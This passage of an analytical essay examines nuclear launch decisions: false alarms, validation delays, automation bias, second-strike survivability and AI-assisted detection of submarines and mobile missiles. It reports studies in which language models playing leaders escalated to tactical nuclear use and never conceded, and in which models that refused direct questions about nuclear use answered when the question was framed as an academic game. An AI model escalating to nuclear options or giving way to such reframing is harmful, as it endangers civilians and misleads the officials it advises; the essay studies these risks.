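Evidence about intentions is usually weak because a frightened opponent behaves much like an aggressive one. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that an opponent is about to attack, and then see it disperse its mobile missiles. If it would disperse them in 90 per cent of cases when planning an attack, and in 60 per cent when only fearing one, the chance rises to about 7 per cent. Five independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 29 per cent. But the signs may not be independent, since fear of an American strike could cause all five, and the chance might then stay near 7 per cent however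 many signs the analysts collected.

More time would help if it brought evidence that an attacker would produce and a frightened defender would not, such as a reliable report of an actual order to attack. Direct talks might also help, and they could change the opponent's intentions as well as reveal them. Waiting can also test a specific prediction. If a source says the attack will come at noon and nothing happens, the source loses credibility, but if the source was right, the country that waited suffers the attack.

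The chance of success is sensitive to small errors. If an opponent has 50 mobile launchers and the United States has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is only about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰), assuming that the outcomes are independent. If an extra day of intelligence work raised the chance for each launcher to 97 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 22 per cent. During that day, however, some launchers would move from the locations already found. More time would also not show how the weapons and the plan would perform in a kind of attack that nobody has ever carried out.

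People may not check intelligence even when they have time. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab that killed more than 150 people during the 2026 war against Iran as a warning about acting on intelligence without adequately verifying it.

### When waiting adds nothing or does harm

Deception can defeat a delay by making a false warning look real or a real one look false. An intruder who knows that officials will look for a second source may supply a false one, and a longer wait gives the intruder more time to do it. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. The experts' answers included both greater confidence in warnings and new ways to undermine the information people use to decide. Both could be true, since software that compares many sources is more useful when the sources are genuine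 but more vulnerable when one intruder can reach them all.

After the June 1980 false alarms, Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could handle a real attack if an enemy had first filled the system with stray data. Officers who had spent half an hour hunting for a fault might dismiss the real warning as another error. Brown similarly told Carter that repeated false warnings must not cause people to ignore a real one. During a checking period, officers therefore have to look for evidence that the attack is real as well as for reasons to doubt it.

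A submarine attack may leave no time for more checking. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records him saying afterwards that it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In such a case, a rule requiring an hour of checking before any response would amount to a decision not to launch under attack.

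Long waits can also make the decision less accurate, because people get tired. An adviser who took the first call at 3 a.m. would probably judge evidence worse 20 hours later, and might agree just to end the discussion. Fresh staff could take over, but they would need time to understand the evidence, and the first team's summary would carry its assumptions. It would be better to give the new staff the original data before the summary.

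Group pressure can also make several opinions little more informative than one. If a general opens a conference by saying that an attack looks real, the officers who then agree with him are no longer independent sources. Petrov appears to have received calls from the general staff while he was still assessing the alarm, and investigators later examined his conduct. An officer who expected the same treatment might well pass a doubtful warning upwards. As a simple precaution, each analyst could record an assessment before joining the call.

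What a government does while it waits can give the other side new evidence to react to. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, and one official would not rule out a chain reaction. Carter had already received a complaint from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, about the 1979 alarm. If bombers took off during a validation period, Soviet or Russian officers could ready their own forces, and American analysts might then take that response as confirmation of the original false warning. Analysts would need to separate what the opponent did before the American alert from what it did afterwards.

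## Does AI support strengthen or empty human confirmation?

AI decision support could provide some of the independent evidence that makes waiting worthwhile, for instance by spotting a sensor fault that an officer would miss. It could also replace the officer's other sources of information, in which case confirming a warning would only mean agreeing with the AI's output. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT.

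### Saved minutes and hidden data

Past false alarms suggest where software could help. In June 1980, a program that compared the command centres' displays could have reported within seconds that the displays disagreed and that the sensors had detected nothing, which would have pointed to a faulty link. In 1995, a program that searched launch notices might have matched the Norwegian rocket to the notice that never reached the radar operators. Such programs would give officers facts they could check by telephone, and would not have to determine whether an attack was under way.

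AI has already saved time in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to identify targets from images and other data. Twenty people in an Army corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

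They used the saved time to attack thousands of targets in a short period. That was the system's purpose, so their example doesn't show that nuclear officers would do the same, but it does show that faster analysis need not lead to more checking. If software gives a high-confidence answer at minute three, a president may feel able to decide at minute five. A validation period would prevent this only if it stayed the same length however early the software answered.

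Shanahan warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in what they know. He argues that an error from a flawed model or enemy tampering could spread through connected systems and grow. One false missile track could then appear at several command centres at once, as the simulated attack did in 1979. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan thinks no existing simulation captures how the whole network would behave in a real crisis.

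Better software could let more false alarms through. Suppose an old system produces 100 false alarms and officers catch 95, so five get past. A new system produces only 20, but officers have come to trust it and catch just 12, so eight get past. They would have to catch at least 75 per cent of the new system's false alarms to do as well as before.

### Testing on attacks that never happened

Because developers of warning software have to simulate large attacks, their tests can be circular. If they train the software on some simulated attacks and test it on the rest, a high score mainly shows that the software has learned the developers' own assumptions about the opponent's missiles. A real attack might include decoys that nobody thought to simulate.

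A program trained on simulations might also make the opposite error. It might classify data like that from the 1979 test attack as a real attack with especially high confidence, because such data would resemble its training examples more closely than data from a real attack would.

Even with perfect simulations, very rare errors are hard to rule out. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A program that detected all of 300 simulated attacks might still miss up to 1 per cent of attacks like them. To show that it raises a false alarm on no more than one in a million days without an attack, testers would need about three million such days with no false alarms, or some 8,200 years. They could replay recordings from many sensors, but readings of the same clouds are not independent trials.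 Strictly speaking, they would also have to start counting trials again after every significant update.

Older warning systems had this problem too, but their engineers could at least trace which fixed rule had triggered an alarm. Tracing the cause is much harder with a large learned model.

### The Soviet VRYAN program

More than forty years ago, the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer model to estimate the risk of a first strike. The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for a sudden nuclear missile attack. According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, released in 2015, it combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The experts behind it considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 per cent and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the figure had fallen to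 about 45.

VRYAN's score measured Soviet strength relative to American strength, not whether the United States was preparing to attack. The experts had assumed that a weaker Soviet Union was more likely to be attacked, and a leader who saw only a score of "45" could not examine that assumption.

KGB officers abroad also looked for signs of preparation, such as lights left on at night in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, officers reported ones they did not believe. Such reports could have seemed to confirm a frightening score. Soviet leaders kept the launch decision throughout, so VRYAN would have met most current promises of human control. Historians disagree about how close the 1983 war scare came to war, and VRYAN's effect on it is uncertain.

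### How often do people follow wrong advice?

People can also make the opposite mistake to automation bias and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with ten or seven seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In eight of the nine conditions, they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

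Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The estimate for people with the most background depends on few participants, though, since only 25 answered both questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because about half of the advice was right.

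In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the first study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the AI's answer, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, against 18 per cent for the comparison group. The paper's headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they also include rounds in which the AI was right.

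Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They also knew more about AI and did much better in the practice rounds, although the estimates adjust for both.

Kahn and colleagues also report that each group rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet kept a correct answer that the AI shared, which is not a rejection. The figure is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions).

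Both too little and too much trust in automated systems have contributed to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence systems misidentified aircraft and three people died, partly because crews relied on the automated settings by default. Efforts to reduce automation bias could therefore lead to deadly errors of the opposite kind if they simply taught officers to distrust software.

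Little is established about AI's part in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, so AI contributed to the wider targeting effort, but this does not show that AI selected the school or that an officer accepted a mistaken AI output. The failure to verify intelligence that Agahi criticises could have happened with or without AI.

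The aircraft experiments differ greatly from a missile warning. Participants had seconds to look at a picture, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Warning officers have checklists and colleagues, but they are also under far more pressure. The experiments also did not test errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) argues that reviewers in civil nuclear regulation may treat the absence of a flag as evidence of safety, even when the system could not have detected the problem. In planning a first strike, the equivalent would be a summary that left out an innocent explanation for the opponent's behaviour.

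### Language models in simulated crises

Language models raise a different concern because they can recommend actions as well as describe events. In 2024 Rivera and others had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary countries. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Those models are now several generations old.

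In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule simulating accidents escalated its choice.

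Payne's finding about deadlines is the most relevant to time-delay rules. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. A model that seems restrained when it has plenty of time may therefore behave differently when it expects to lose soon. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, and the study included few games.

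The game gave a player trying to win good reasons to escalate that a real president would not have, so the 95 per cent figure should not be read as a forecast. The side that escalated more gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Some leaders' instructions also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

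Having a model play a leader shows how it reasons when it has a side, a goal and the power to act, but not whether it would recommend a strike to an official or whether the official would agree. However, an adviser can do harm without recommending a strike. If a model that never conceded in Payne's games also left concessions out of a list of options, the president might not notice. Testers could check for such omissions directly.

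In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing AI as an adviser. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country receiving the advice. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

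Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. These results are very different from Payne's, probably in part because Jensen and colleagues gave their models no territory to win and asked for a single recommendation instead of running a long contest.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Asking several times would reveal some of the uncertainty, but agreement would not prove that the advice was good. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

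Wording also affected the models' choices. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, three models chose nuclear threats or use more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested the effect of language on nine models in the last round of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the opponent could not retaliate. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several had refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all answered when it was presented as an academic game, so testers who saw only the refusals would have misjudged them.

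*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, suggests that AI support may systematically push decision makers towards aggression. The model experiments do not establish this, because no person received the advice. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and their scenarios did not let a model request more information, the response a validation period is meant to encourage. The missing experiment would give trained officers the same crisis with and without AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and compare their decisions.

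### When the information is accurate

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that accurate information would not be enough because people have two blind spots. The first, which they call psychic numbing, is that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The second is that an urgent goal, such as saving troops, can crowd out attention to the longer-term consequences of nuclear war. They say AI makes both worse by delivering information faster than leaders can absorb it.

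They cite an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and prevent further American military deaths. When participants saw only one nuclear option, 31.6 per cent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and only slightly fewer, 27.6 per cent, supported one that would kill two million.

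When researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent. Slovic and Lin conclude that the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable. That effect seems modest, since about 35 per cent chose the smaller strike, compared with 31.6 per cent of those who had seen it alone. Still, showing people more nuclear options did not make them less willing to use one.

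The participants were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, whereas a president would have advisers and much more at stake. But the result matters for any software that drafts military options. A tool that includes a very destructive strike for completeness might make a smaller nuclear strike look moderate, even if everything it states is accurate. Reviewers should check which options appear together and whether they include waiting and non-nuclear responses.

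Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official suspects that the opponent is preparing to attack. Confirming that the launchers had moved would not show whether the official was right or the opponent was merely frightened.

### What would make confirmation a real check?

Human confirmation is useful only if the person is likely to say no when the AI is wrong. The officer needs a way to discover the error, a reason to look for it and enough practice to recognise it. This implies five conditions, some better supported by evidence than others.

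Officers need access to the underlying data as well as the alert. In the aircraft experiments, most participants resisted wrong advice when the picture contained enough detail to check it. They changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft or allowed less time. This evidence is indirect because neither experiment compared people with and without the data.

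They should also record their own assessment before they see the machine's. Stein argues that a reviewer who routinely sees AI output first gradually stops reviewing independently. This is plausible, but it is not an experimental result, and the aircraft experiments cannot test it because every participant answered before receiving advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to verify outputs independently. For a missile warning, an officer could spend the first minute with the unprocessed sensor data and enter a judgement before the software reveals its own.

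A separate channel would give officers evidence that hasn't passed through the same software. The case for such a channel rests mainly on the calculation of how independent sensors reduce false alarms, and on the false alarms themselves, rather than on psychological experiments. The channel must actually be separate, which may be hard to tell when AI is widely used. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Without disclosure, two intelligence reports might look independent even though both relied on the same model's summary.

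The software should state its uncertainty, and some experimental evidence supports this. West Point cadets switched after 8.5 per cent of the advice from a well-tested adviser, compared with 4.6 per cent when the adviser was still in testing. The young civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. A label may therefore help mainly people who have learned what it means. In this experiment, though, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result shows that cadets noticed it, not that it improved their decisions. A statement about the particular warning would be more useful, for example that it resembled nothing in the training data. Long explanations are not necessarily better, since Kahn and colleagues note that demanding ones can increase misplaced trust.

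Officers also need practice with wrong outputs. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This condition is probably the best supported of the five, although the evidence is not from nuclear warning. As warning software improves, officers will need more deliberate practice because they will rarely see it fail. Exercises could include convincing false alarms and simulated attacks that the software misses. Trainers would have to keep these exercises completely separate from the live system, because in 1979 a training scenario on the live system caused a false alarm.

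A president cannot personally meet most of these conditions, because he has no time to read radar data and may have practised the procedure only a few times. He depends on officers who can meet them, so his briefing should include their first, unaided assessment, the software's assessment, and any disagreement between the two. If every officer changed their mind after seeing the software's assessment, he should hear that too, and ask what new evidence persuaded them.

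## Does a secure second strike remove the need for speed?

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In principle, a country that has it can wait to check a warning before it fires. This assumes that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, and that someone with the authority to order their use would also survive, with working communications. It also assumes that the opponent knows both of these things, so it cannot hope to escape retaliation by striking first. If all three assumptions hold, waiting adds little risk while a mistaken launch would be catastrophic, so a president should put accuracy ahead of speed.

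The US government has accepted much of this. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration kept the option of launching under attack but wrote that the United States "does not rely" on it for a credible response. Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp quote the passage in War on the Rocks and argue that the United States should give up the option.

### How sure would a president need to be?

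Missiles already in flight will land whether or not the president launches, so the only loss from waiting is what he loses by responding later. He might lose missiles in their silos, a chance to hit enemy weapons still on the ground, or the ability to respond at all. W stands for this loss, and F stands for the loss from launching on a false warning. F includes everyone the American missiles would kill and everyone who would die when the other country fired back.

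If p is the probability that the attack is real, launching risks losing F with probability 1 − p, and waiting risks losing W with probability p. Launching has the lower expected loss only when

(1 − p) × F < p × W, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + W).

| W as a share of F | Launch only if the chance of a real attack exceeds | Is a 91 per cent warning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | No |
| 5% | 95% | No |
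| 10% | 91% | About break-even |
| 50% | 67% | Yes |
| 100% | 50% | Yes |

In the earlier example, the chance of a real attack is 91 per cent when two independent sensors agree. On that warning, the president should wait if the loss from waiting is 5 per cent of the loss from a mistaken launch, but should launch if the two losses are equal. When the sensors share a fault and the chance falls to 9 per cent, launching makes sense only if the loss from waiting is at least about ten times the loss from a mistaken launch.

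W equals F only if responding late is as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake, which is hard to believe for a country whose submarines would survive. A president who waits can also see which silos the attacker has emptied and avoid wasting warheads on them, so W could even be negative, and then no degree of certainty would justify hurrying.

The model is crude. It treats p, F and W as known numbers, although people could only guess at them. It allows only two choices, although a delayed "decide under attack" order could reduce W without committing the president to an immediate launch. Its result also depends on whose deaths the president counts, since a president who ignored foreign deaths would have a smaller F and would launch on weaker evidence. Finally, it assumes a fixed chance of attack, although an opponent might behave differently if it knew the United States would wait.

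W also changes with time, which matters for any rule that sets a length of delay. Waiting half an hour for the first explosions could have very different consequences from waiting half a day to investigate them.

### Would enough weapons survive?

Montoya and Kemp simulated four Russian attacks on the 400 American silo missiles, running each one 10,000 times. With one warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 missiles survived. When Russia fired all its deployed ballistic missiles, aiming nearly 1,400 warheads at the silos, about 102 survived. They assumed that no Russian missile failed and that no explosion disturbed the warheads arriving behind it, so they probably overstated the damage. Their counts of surviving missiles also exclude about 1,000 American warheads on submarines and hundreds more for bombers.

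They then argue that the United States would lose almost nothing useful by waiting. They estimate that an American plan to destroy Russia's missile silos and its bases for mobile missiles, bombers and submarines would need 300 of the 400 American silo-based missiles, leaving 100 for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, Russia's missiles would already have been launched, so there would be little point in hitting their silos. The roughly 102 surviving American missiles could then cover the targets originally assigned to the other 100.

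This works for an all-out attack but less well for a smaller one. If Russia fired only one warhead at each silo, it would keep about 1,000 warheads on its other ballistic missiles. The president might badly want to destroy those before Russia could use them, but would have about 205 silo missiles left for a task that required 300. Submarines could make up the difference, so W would be fairly small but not zero.

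A missile can also survive without anyone being able to fire it. The simulated attacks targeted only silos. In their reply, *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* (War on the Rocks), Adam Lowther and Derek Williams note that the missiles depend on 45 launch control centres, backed up by an airborne launch system. A real attacker would presumably target the control centres too, and the surviving missiles might then depend on a few aircraft to launch them.

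Lowther and Williams have three other objections. If the missiles could not launch promptly, Russia could strike, use satellites to see which silos it had missed, and strike those again. Submarines in port and bombers on the ground would be easy targets for cruise missiles, and the bomber force has not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991. Finally, they expect an attack to begin with strikes on warning satellites and command systems, which would leave the president not knowing what was happening.

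The possibility of a second wave matters most for a time-delay rule because it limits how long a president could wait and still have silo missiles to use. Lowther and Williams raise it as a reason not to take missiles off alert. A president who waited 35 minutes would lose the missiles destroyed by the first wave, and one who waited four hours might also lose most of the rest and have to retaliate with submarines.

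The objection about ports and airfields is weaker. Lowther and Williams accept that submarines on patrol in the deep ocean are survivable. If Russia destroyed American bases with cruise missiles, it would reveal that a war had begun, which would make a later missile warning much more believable. The president would then have less need for a long check.

A second strike would require very few surviving submarines. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker that destroyed all but one would therefore not have won in any meaningful sense.

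### Would anyone be left to give the order?

The premise about leaders and communications is the weaker one for the United States. Only a few people can lawfully order retaliation, and they work in well-known places. The network that serves them has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites that an opponent could attack. Hays reports that China is deploying a range of anti-satellite weapons and that Russia may be preparing to put a nuclear weapon in low orbit. He also warns that replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems opens new routes for cyberattack.

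Falcone and colleagues point out that if officials discovered hostile code in nuclear equipment, they could lose confidence in their ability to retaliate. A president might then launch early because he doubted the force would work later, even if the code had done no damage. Shaw and colleagues add that an attacker could use AI and commercially available data to identify the people who run nuclear forces, and then harass, deceive or blackmail them.

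Completely paralysing a state's nuclear command would still be very hard. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, and the curve of the earth hides airborne command posts from distant radar. Winter-Levy sees cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, but he lists several obstacles. These networks are among the best protected any state has. An intruder who stayed inside one for long would risk being discovered, which might itself provoke a war. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, because the test might look like the start of an attack.

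He thinks a cyberattack might at least delay a response. A delay would matter a great deal to a country that had to fire within minutes, but much less to one whose submarines could wait until somebody restored contact.

Britain has prepared for the loss of its leaders with letters to submarine captains, and Russia with its "Dead Hand" system. The United States has no publicly known equivalent, so the sudden death of the president and his successors is probably the largest part of its W. A quick launch is a poor remedy because a submarine missile fired at Washington from nearby might leave the president only a few minutes to decide, when the evidence would be weakest. Protecting successors and adding communication links would reduce W without making a launch on a false alarm more likely.

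### Can AI expose submarines?

Most of the argument so far depends on submarines staying hidden. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that American missile submarines patrol largely alone in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so navies search mainly by sound, either listening for a submarine's own noise (passive sonar) or sending out pulses and listening for the echo (active sonar). Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided under water.

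AI might help find submarines by picking a faint pattern out of the noise, or by combining sonar with magnetic sensors and satellite radar. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the main detection technologies, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only using AI to process passive sonar could improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied, so submarines may be getting harder to find.

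Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because the side hiding submarines can use the same technology as the side searching for them. Sensors are easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than across a distant ocean. Submarines can also use decoys, and navies can jam sensors, which limits how much information an algorithm can recover from the data.

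Other forecasts suggest that submarines may become much easier to find. Asia Times reports David Stupples's view that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. An article from City St George's, a London university, describes satellites that detect ripples and temperature changes on the surface above a moving submarine. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Chinese developers of an AI system for hunting submarines hope to link it to drone swarms, ships and underwater robots. *Transparent Oceans?: The Coming SSBN Counter-Detection Task May Be Insuperable*, by the Australian team of Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, set out to take a scientific view of future detection of SSBNs, which are nuclear-powered missile submarines.

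Some Chinese articles have claimed that a system of this kind would cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, cited by Asia Times, reply that the system would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even if the claim were correct, an attacker could not count on destroying every submarine. If ten were at sea and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Assuming independence overstates that chance, however, because a new sensor that worked against one submarine would probably work against its sister ships.

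Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a better case for worry because his argument does not depend on a breakthrough in a single sensor. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI would get these savings before its rival did. It could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop missiles launched by any forces that survived.

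Pimpale's evidence accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending, so eliminating those costs entirely would make the product two or three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. He expects that to become cheaper too, because component prices also include a lot of engineering labour. He may be right, but welding, launching and testing would still take time, and the rival would see the satellites going up.

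The studies of particular technologies are persuasive about the next several years. Their longer forecasts are less reliable because AI may speed up research. Winter-Levy acknowledges that AI might invent methods nobody has thought of, and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, says that very rapid AI progress could change the calculation.

Even if an attacker could track every submarine, a fast launch of submarine missiles would not be the obvious answer. The attacker would try to sink all the submarines at about the time it fired its own missiles, before a president could finish assessing the warning. Retaliation would then depend on the silo missiles, which the president would lose by waiting.

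### Mobile missiles are easier to find

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide in forests, under bridges or in tunnels. Finding these launchers is a more familiar task for AI. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and that software can learn to recognise the launchers from the many published photographs of them.

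Speed matters because a launcher keeps moving after a satellite captures an image of it. Suppose it can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction. If analysts need 20 minutes to find it in the image and a missile needs ten more to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If software cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks to about 380 square kilometres. The attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover it, but still many for a single launcher.

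In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) concluded that China's DF-31 missiles were not guaranteed to survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, but doubted that a proposed American radar system could track them continuously. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, estimated that tracking would require 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

That price may be out of date. SpaceX alone had more than 8,000 satellites in orbit by late 2025, compared with fewer than 500 government-operated ones in the 1990s, according to Shaw and colleagues. But according to the thesis, cheap countermeasures could also defeat the satellites, and those have not become more expensive. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoy trucks. In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites and move its launchers while the satellites could not track them.

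Mobile missiles therefore look more exposed than submarines, especially early in a crisis, when many are still in their garages. An attacker might be confident of destroying most of them, but it would find it much harder to justify confidence in destroying them all, because it cannot rehearse the attack against the real targets.

### States with fewer places to hide

The argument for waiting is stronger for some nuclear states than for others. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* (Rodriguez 2019) notes that both countries have had a secure second strike for decades. But Russia's position is weaker than the American one. Most Russian ballistic missiles carry several warheads, so Russia would lose more warheads than the United States with each silo destroyed. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks at five Russian air bases, one of them 2,700 miles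 from the Ukrainian border, and reportedly hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

Russian and Chinese submarines are also easier for the United States to detect, and their ports are near American allies. Stefanick writes that both countries keep these submarines in "bastions", home waters that aircraft, ships and mines can protect. The United States had 96 attack submarines in its two oceans in 1985, when it planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in their bastions. It had 50 in 2022 and does not emphasise such attacks in public. Still, the head of US Pacific Command told Congress in 2018 that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered". In a conventional war, American crews hunting conventionally armed Chinese submarines might sink one that carries nuclear missiles, and Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was attacking their deterrent.

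A country with a small nuclear force does not always need to launch quickly. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it has no silo missiles to lose and would gain almost nothing by launching on warning. Its risk is concentrated in the submarine on patrol, because finding it could expose the whole deterrent. North Korea has a much harder problem, because its arsenal is small and an effective first strike might destroy nearly all of it. Its W could plausibly approach F, which would lower its launch threshold towards 50 per cent.

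A secure American force lets an American president wait, but it does not make waiting safer for a rival that fears being disarmed. Suppose better American tracking raised the harm China would suffer by waiting during a real attack from 5 to 50 per cent of the harm of a mistaken launch. China's threshold for launching would fall from 95 to 67 per cent certainty that an attack was real. Its leaders would previously have waited to check a warning that was 91 per cent likely to be real, but would now launch on it. The improved American sensors would therefore put the United States in more danger from a Chinese false alarm.

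Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that worries about a first strike using AI that might find hidden nuclear forces could make states quick to fire in a crisis, even if those worries were unjustified. Pimpale expects governments to shorten their decision times before the systems he describes are finished. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns of an arms race if countries come to doubt their second-strike capability.

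*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that countries worried about their ability to retaliate are the most likely to tolerate risky automation. If so, human confirmation would be weakest in these countries, which also have the most reason to act quickly.

### Striking first to limit the damage

A deliberate first strike has no incoming missiles to race against. A president with a secure second strike does not need to fire first to avoid being disarmed, and if the opponent has one too, he cannot expect to disarm it. The main rationale left for a large first strike is damage limitation, which is also the aim that loses most from delay. (A small first use to stop a conventional defeat, or to protect an ally, has a different purpose.)

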